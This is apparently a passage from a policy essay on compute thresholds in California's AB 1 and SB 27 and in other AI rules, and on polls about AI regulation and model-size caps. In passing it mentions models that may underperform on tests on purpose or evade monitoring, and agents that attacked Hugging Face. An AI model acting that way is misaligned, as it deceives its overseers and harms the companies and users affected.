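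A drafter could answer most of Sacks's objection by keeping the 10^25 threshold for models and adding a test of company size. Applying SB 53's revenue test at 10^25 would place some burden on start-ups, but it would not require them to write a safety framework.

Whether companies would make separate versions depends on what the draft allows abroad. Tests and security work would cover the same model in every market. But if a federal ban applied only to release in the United States, a company could offer Americans a weaker version and sell the blocked model elsewhere. That would be odd for a model that might cause more than 50 deaths, since a user abroad could direct it against Americans. A ban on release anywhere would stop American companies from doing this, but not a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

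### AB 1: a lower line and evaluators inside the company

California's legislature opened its new session on December 7, 2026, with several bills on frontier AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25. Mowshowitz summarizes the rest of the bill as embedded evaluators, real enforcement and generally stricter duties. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. It provides for an emergency shutdown and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor, and the Assembly speaker is a co-author.

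AB 1, like SB 53, uses compute to decide which models and companies the law covers, without limiting how large a model may be. The largest change is the embedded evaluators, which PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes as independent safety auditors who would work inside the companies. They could notice problems that a yearly audit like Illinois's might miss, including any that arise in tests before release.

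A company could not avoid this by making a separate version for California, because the evaluators would examine development and testing, which the company does for all its markets at once. Anthropic had already planned something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it will embed outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. As with safety frameworks, the law would require competitors to do what one company had promised.

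If AB 1 passes, California will have the same threshold as the EU, 10^25. There is little evidence that this would be a Brussels Effect. Anthropic's stated reason for 10^25 is that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models, and 10^25 is the obvious choice for a legislator who wants a lower round number. European law may still have made the change easier to accept, because the large developers that sell in Europe already have duties for models above 10^25.

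### SB 27: a limit on the share of compute

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would set a 10^25 compute threshold for coverage and limit the share of its computing that a company may spend on AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who favor the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe the details in *Analyzing SB 27*.

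The bill covers any "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained at least one model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the last twelve months, counting compute and staff pay. Its supporters expect it to cover about five companies, which Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls the fastest-moving laboratories. From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of such a company's compute that could go to frontier research, including training, experiments and the work of AI agents. The bill does not yet give the percentage. The state's Office of Emergency Services could later adjust the limits, set a minimum for safety work or restrict progress in other ways.

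A cap on the share of compute that a company spends on research differs from a cap on model size, because the company can do more research as its total compute grows. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on research into new capabilities. Under a 15% cap, it would have to cut that research by more than three-quarters if its total compute stayed the same. If its total compute became 4.3 times as large and all the growth went to customers and safety, it could do as much research as before. At the fourfold yearly growth that You reports for Anthropic's spending, that would take a little over a year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

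The share is hard to measure. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose its method. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research at 16 bits and half for customers at 8 bits. Research then accounts for 50% of the chips but only 33% of the operations, and the company could report the lower figure without changing how it uses its chips.

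SB 27 would also impose a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights, though the bill still leaves its length blank. During that period, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

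Lifland and colleagues' main objection is that both limits exempt models below 10^25. They think algorithms are already improving so quickly that a new model below the line could outperform the older, larger ones that a waiting period of several months would allow. That requires very fast progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, they improve by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. A new model just below 10^25 would then match a six-month-old model that took 2.4 × 10^25. Matching a six-month-old model of 10^26 would require a tenfold gain. But Ho and colleagues made their estimate before AI systems did much of the research, and a company can also distill a large model into a small one. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would make it less important whether new models below the line can outperform older,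 larger ones.

The exemption also affects which companies are covered, because only spending on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion. A company might avoid coverage by moving much of its research to smaller models. It could also leave research to start-ups, which could use its newest models without a waiting period and without adding to its share. The bill requires monthly reports on how companies divide their compute between research, customers and reducing risk, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, but independent verification begins only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher.

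None of these ways around SB 27 involves a separate product for California, because the bill regulates research, and companies don't do separate research for each market. If the cap slowed Anthropic or OpenAI, their customers in every country would get new models later, so duties on a handful of companies would have effects worldwide without anyone following the law voluntarily. The law would not slow a Chinese developer that does no business in California. The covered companies would also have a strong motive to ask Congress for the same limits on all their American competitors.

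| Proposal | What compute does | Could a separate version for one market satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's federal draft | Defines covered models, at 10^25 | Possibly, if a ban applies only to release in the United States |
| AB 1 | Defines covered models and companies, at 10^25 | No, because evaluators watch the company's development work |
| SB 27, research cap | Helps define coverage, at 10^25, and is itself limited as a share | No, because the cap applies to research for every market |
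| SB 27, waiting period | Defines models that must wait, at 10^25 | No, though the company could do its research with smaller models |

Congress could stop both Californian bills. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. SB 27 would be especially vulnerable because a law on how companies may use their computers for research more clearly regulates development than a duty to publish a safety plan does.

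### Revenue, research spending and measured ability

Revenue is the simplest alternative to compute. Companies already calculate it, accountants check it and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. It also covers the whole company, so selling a weaker model in one state doesn't affect whether the rule applies unless it reduces total sales. But a large laboratory can have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. Under SB 53 such a company would have only the basic duties, however capable its model.

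A test of research spending would cover that company. It would also reflect how developers now spend their money better than the size of a single training run does. The test requires more accounting judgment than a revenue test, since a company has to decide which salaries and experiments count as frontier research. SB 27's version counts only work on models above 10^25, so it still depends on the ageing threshold that a spending test could have replaced. A bill that counted all spending on general-purpose AI would avoid this problem, but it could cover a company that spends $1 billion on harmless products.

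Lawmakers could also base limits on a model's loss after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits partly in terms of loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answers that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which is where much recent ability comes from. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Total training compute includes that stage. Loss can also overstate gains in ability. Radar Digital reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, without a matching acceleration in measured ability.

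Anthropic would rather combine measurements of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. The last measure is new to regulation and hard to verify. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but the company's own models supplied the ratings. Scores on ability tests depend on the tools and time that testers allow, and a model may do worse on purpose. These tests also can't be run until the model exists.

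The EU combines a compute threshold with evidence of a model's abilities, which can override the presumption based on compute in either direction. This allows more disputes than a compute threshold alone would, and a small office has to settle them.

A threshold based on ability would also make Josephson's escape route less attractive. Under a compute rule, a company with efficient methods can stay below the threshold and still sell an excellent model. Under an ability rule, a company could avoid the law in one market only by selling a less capable model there, and customers could buy a better one from a competitor that complied.

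## What the public wants: polls on AI rules and on model size

Josephson's second reason for doubting that a compute rule would spread was that the public showed no wish for strict rules on model size. Pollsters have since asked Americans and Britons many questions about AI, but hardly any about model size. Most people favor safety rules, often by wide margins.

### Voters and buyers

Public preference affects diffusion at two points. Voters matter first, because a strict rule has to be passed and enforced before it can spread. A legislature is more likely to pass such a rule without weakening it if voters want it, and officials find a popular rule easier to enforce. Following Bradford, Josephson expects this support mainly in rich places, which can better afford to give up some business profit for protection. He also expects it to change with events. American demand for regulation rose from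 the 1960s, as Americans heard alarming stories about thalidomide, contaminated cranberries and oil spills.

Once a rule exists, buyers influence how companies respond to it. Compliance can make an AI product more expensive or less useful. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if customers in the regulated market then buy much less of it, that market becomes less valuable and a company is more willing to leave. Customers elsewhere may take compliance as a sign that the product is trustworthy, which makes selling the compliant version everywhere more attractive to the company.

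In the earlier comparison between one version and two, these customers' tastes affect G, the extra profit from selling an unregulated version abroad. A company that would otherwise sell two versions would switch to one only if customers abroad valued the safeguards enough to bring G below the fixed cost of the second version. If they are indifferent to the safeguards, G depends only on the costs and the blocked requests.

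Polls of voters are weak evidence about what people will buy. Someone may vote to restrict every company's models and still pay for the most capable one while it is legal, since one purchase makes almost no difference to the danger.

*How do people feel about AI* (2023), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, comes closer to measuring what buyers want. In it, 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. That might help a compliant product sell, but it doesn't show that people would pay more for one or accept a weaker model. Worry about AI also hasn't kept people from using it. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by February 2023, and in a poll that July, 62% of American voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

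### An hour of searching in August 2022

Josephson searched for an hour for discussion of model size and found nothing useful. He granted that this did not prove a lack of support, but he thought that if a policy had wide public backing, twenty minutes of targeted searching would turn up something relevant. He found just as little about training methods and equipment. People were discussing privacy, bias, explainability (whether anyone can tell why a model gave its answer) and which decisions a model should be allowed to make. Lawmakers had similar concerns. California had banned facial recognition in police body cameras and was drafting limits on AI in hiring.

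The only opinion survey Josephson cites is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on answers from 2,000 Americans in 2018. Among the AI policy issues it listed, respondents rated data privacy the most important and the third most likely to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. Josephson uses this to support his rule on training data, not as evidence about compute, and notes that the survey was not specific to California.

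Another result from that survey would have helped his case. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalog of polls last updated in January 2024, respondents gave low priority to critical failures of AI systems and to making AI's values match people's. Compute rules target these problems, among others.

A search like Josephson's can show that nobody was campaigning for a policy, which matters because legislators respond to campaigns, but not what people would say if asked. Opinions on abortion or gun control are easy to find online because people already hold them and argue about them. Hardly anyone has a ready opinion on how much computation a company should be allowed to use to train a model, so the public's silence is equally consistent with indifference, opposition and support. He also searched three months before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people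 had used a language model.

His conclusion is broader than his search. He thought popular support for "AI regulation" was unlikely unless opinion changed or the issue could be tied to a concern such as privacy. But pollsters had already found support for regulation in general. In a 2017 Morning Consult survey of 2,200 Americans, listed in AI Impacts' catalog, 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14% disagreed. In a 2022 survey by MITRE and Harris, 82% thought AI should be regulated.

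### The questions closest to a size limit

None of the polls discussed here includes a question on whether the law should limit a model's size or the number of operations used to train it, but several include related questions.

The closest poll question comes from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 64% of American respondents in 2023 supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Such a ban would limit computing capacity and be stricter than any compute threshold now in force. But the question doesn't give a number, and respondents may have reacted mainly to the words "smarter than humans". Nearly as many, 63%, supported banning smarter-than-human AI itself, which suggests that the size of the data center made little difference to them.

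Whether a question asked about support or opposition also affected the answers. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, leaving 29% who did not. When the researchers asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it.

Other questions are about how powerful a model is. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates caution about AI, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 voters in September 2023. The institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 67% wanted to restrict AI models' power. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* says the 67% wanted to regulate research into more powerful models, which is a different policy. Neither policy requires a limit on size, since a company with efficient methods can train a powerful model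 with comparatively little compute.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a better test. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and offered them pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
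| Mandatory safety standards or the ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| The ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the higher figure as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than support for a ban, which seems right. The wording probably increased the standards' lead over no regulation, because the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The wording matters less for the choice between standards and a ban, since both options promised protection from dangerous AI.

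When pollsters ask about computing power, they mostly ask who should have it. In the September 2023 survey, 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and 9% did not. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 people, where the question included arguments for and against, 61% supported restrictions, 10% opposed them and 30% didn't know. More recently, the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported that 66% of likely voters supported a bill to strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports. Someone could hold all these views and still be happy for American companies to train models of any size.

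In a survey of 1,006 adults by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), 81% thought the government should build its own cloud computing system for AI scientists, so that they would not have to pay large technology companies, and 68% wanted to break up the big AI companies. Both answers reflect a dislike of concentrated private power, which a limit on training compute would address only indirectly.

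Opposition to data centers is the strongest sign that people want to limit computing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition later rose to 61%, with protests in dozens of states and a pause on permits for large data centers in New York and Texas.

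This is still poor evidence of demand for smaller models. Americans' broader views of AI stayed the same while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, so the increase probably has more to do with the buildings than with what companies train in them. A local ban would not stop a developer from training a model in another state. Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the June 2026 survey, 57% preferred banning local data centers to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with safety requirements and help for workers.

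A conjoint experiment could separate these motives. Respondents choose between made-up policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Its policies varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and at what level authority lay. A similar experiment could include a cap on training compute to test whether people support the cap itself or only want the safety that might come with it.

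### SB 1047 under different descriptions

Pollsters have asked about California's vetoed SB 1047 more than about any other compute rule. Their results range from strong support to clear opposition, depending on how they described the bill.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,000 Californians on July 9, 2024, and the Future of Life Institute announced the results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Both organizations advocate caution about AI. The question in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions, and it included arguments from both sides.

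A month later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that a plurality opposed the bill. Respondents first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. They then read that SB 1047 could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they ignored "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. They read no argument for the bill. Few small start-ups would have faced such fines, since SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The memo doesn't name who paid for the poll.

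*SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, written from the supporters' side, calls this a biased poll released by the bill's opponents. The AI Policy Institute, whose polls had also drawn criticism, then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. It reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

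| Survey | Respondents | Description of SB 1047 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 likely voters | New agency, fines for start-ups, companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, September 2024 | 1,018 likely voters | Safety protocols, audits, new board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

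The September poll is the best guide because people who disagreed about the bill agreed on the poll's wording. Support still depended on what respondents were told. When they heard which politicians, companies and scientists were on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

Other favorable polls came from people with a stake in the result. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a national YouGov survey in which 80% of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign, according to the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The *California Likely Voter Survey* found 77% support in the state for the proposal as the survey described it.

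None of the three questions in the table mentioned 10^26 operations. The joint poll referred to "large AI models", and a separate question in the July poll asked whether companies should have to test large models for catastrophic abilities. 67% supported this and 11% opposed it. Most Californians therefore seem to accept a law that singles out large models for testing, but this doesn't show that they want models to be smaller.

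SB 53 does not appear in these polls. The closest result concerns a Massachusetts bill that, among other AI rules, would require major developers to create safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports that 75% of the state's voters supported it. Anthropic, which has long favored more oversight than many of its competitors, sponsored the poll.

### Pauses and bans

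In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4. Pollsters quickly tested support for a pause, and AI Impacts lists the results. On April 3, after reading a message in favor of a pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% of 20,810 Americans supported one and 13% opposed it. About a week later, with modified wording, 58% supported it and 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave 2,444 people arguments for and against a pause on AI research, and 51% supported it while 25% opposed it. By July, 49% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll supported a "legally enforced" pause on advanced research and 25% opposed it.

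These questions describe somewhat different policies, so wording does not explain the whole 20-point drop. But wording can affect answers even within a single survey. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,053 people, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 33% disagreed. When the same people had to choose between faster and slower progress, with no option to keep the current pace, 83% chose slower.

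Bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are also popular. In the September 2023 survey, 63% of American voters agreed that regulation should aim to prevent it and 16% disagreed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

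British opinion is similar. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a policy, commissioned another YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reports that 60% again favoured banning "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Public First, a polling company, found that only 21% of British adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and that 40% had not known leading laboratories were trying.

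Support falls when a ban would affect AI in general. When Public First asked 2,052 Americans in March 2023 about banning new research into AI, 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one. In the same poll, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% to keep its pace as it was and 11% to speed it up.

A compute cap could resemble either kind of ban, depending on where it is set. A cap far above today's largest training runs would stop only future systems, as a ban on superintelligence would. The strictest proposals for international agreements would prohibit training models like some that people already use. The polls on superintelligence provide little evidence of whether voters would accept such a limit.

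### Broad support that rarely decides a vote

Surveys by organizations that don't campaign on AI also find majorities for regulation. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A University of Maryland survey found 78% in favor of letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, almost the same share as in 2024. The RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 adults and found very strong support for monitoring the most capable systems.

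People support specific requirements for AI developers more readily than a large role for government. In an April 2023 Ipsos survey of 1,120 Americans, 74% favored licenses or certifications for AI developers and 12% opposed them. Only 38% of the same respondents wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor one. In another Ipsos survey two months later, 27% trusted the federal government to regulate AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyzed the 2023 AIMS data, found that people who trusted government more also favored regulation more, while those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions. A voter who distrusts both could favor a rule but doubt that anyone will enforce it.

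Party differences matter for whether other states copy these laws, since only Democratic governors have signed them so far. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences on AI safety negligible, since 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Annenberg found a much larger gap, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. The two results are compatible because many Republicans may accept safety standards in principle without wanting the government to do more than it already does. The America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but that the prospect of Chinese leadership weakened this preference.

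Answers about which level of government should act also depend on the question. Rosenblatt found that Californians preferred, by 51% to 25%, that the federal government handle AI safety policy. But in the joint poll a month later, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. In June 2026, half of likely American voters said they would let states regulate until Congress passed a law, another 20% would let them regulate indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating. Many people apparently want a national rule but don't mind a state going first, as California did with the exhaust standards that later spread.

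These percentages mostly don't measure how much people care. In a 2023 Fox News poll, AI ranked 13th of 16 issues by the share of voters concerned about it. In Rethink Priorities' survey that April, 71% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The AI Policy Institute, which has an incentive to stress public concern, described AI in 2024 as less salient than other political issues.

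In the July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were unsure. If a representative backed the bill, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, while 47% said it would make no difference.

Many respondents also know little about AI. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey rated their knowledge as basic or working. They can still have good reasons to want companies to test AI products, as people do with medicines they don't understand. But their opinion on a technical detail such as a compute limit would probably depend heavily on how the pollster explained it.

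AI may be becoming a bigger political issue. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters expected it to grow in importance. That survey ended a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't reflect any effect the attack had on opinion. Such an event might increase public demand for rules, as the cranberry scare and oil spills once did, though the victims were a company and some of its customers, and no one was hurt.

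### Whether a threshold needs demand for smaller models

Josephson looked for the wrong kind of demand. A voter who wanted the safety features in his hypothetical rule had a reason to support it even without an opinion about the threshold, just as someone can want large companies audited without caring which revenue figure defines "large".

The laws passed since then support this. The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea adopted compute thresholds without any visible public demand for smaller models. Officials and experts chose the numbers, and the public debate was mostly about what companies with models above the thresholds should have to do. Public demand for such requirements was easy to find by 2023, if not in 2022.

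Josephson's pessimism could still be right for a different reason. Weak demand may explain why the American laws are so mild, and mild laws bring other countries little benefit even if they spread. Customers in other countries gain something when a company follows SB 53 everywhere, but much less than they would from SB 1047's audits and ban on dangerous releases.

The polls suggest that strict duties already had majority support but too little public pressure behind them. In the July 2024 survey, 73% of Californians supported an emergency shutdown capability and 6% opposed it. Support was 70% for liability for catastrophic harm and 59% for tracking by cloud companies. SB 53 contains none of these three measures. There was little risk of losing votes when Newsom vetoed the first bill and legislators weakened the second, while the affected companies studied every clause. Voters also wanted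 the industry to do well. In Rosenblatt's poll, 80% considered it important for California to be the leader in AI, although the question followed a paragraph about the jobs that might result.

The gap between public support and legislation is even clearer in Britain. In January 2025, 82% of adults supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Security Institute and 71% supported licensing, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). By the end of the year, the government still had not introduced the bill it had promised. Large majorities are therefore also a poor guide to which countries will copy California's or the EU's laws.

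A true cap on compute would need stronger public demand than a threshold does. Its drawbacks are easier to see, because companies would have to withhold or abandon better models and could not get an exemption by passing a safety test. Supporters would also have to show why mandatory standards were not enough. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between such standards and a ban on more powerful systems, only 21% preferred the ban. Even SB 27's cap on research computing goes further than what these majorities have clearly endorsed.

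Buyers would not help a cap on model size spread to other countries. If one country banned the sale of models above a certain size, companies could keep selling larger ones elsewhere, and the cap would spread through the market only if customers there preferred a weaker model. Some might, if they saw the smaller model as safer. But most people who want a limit on powerful AI want it to apply to everyone, which requires a law in their own country or an international agreement.
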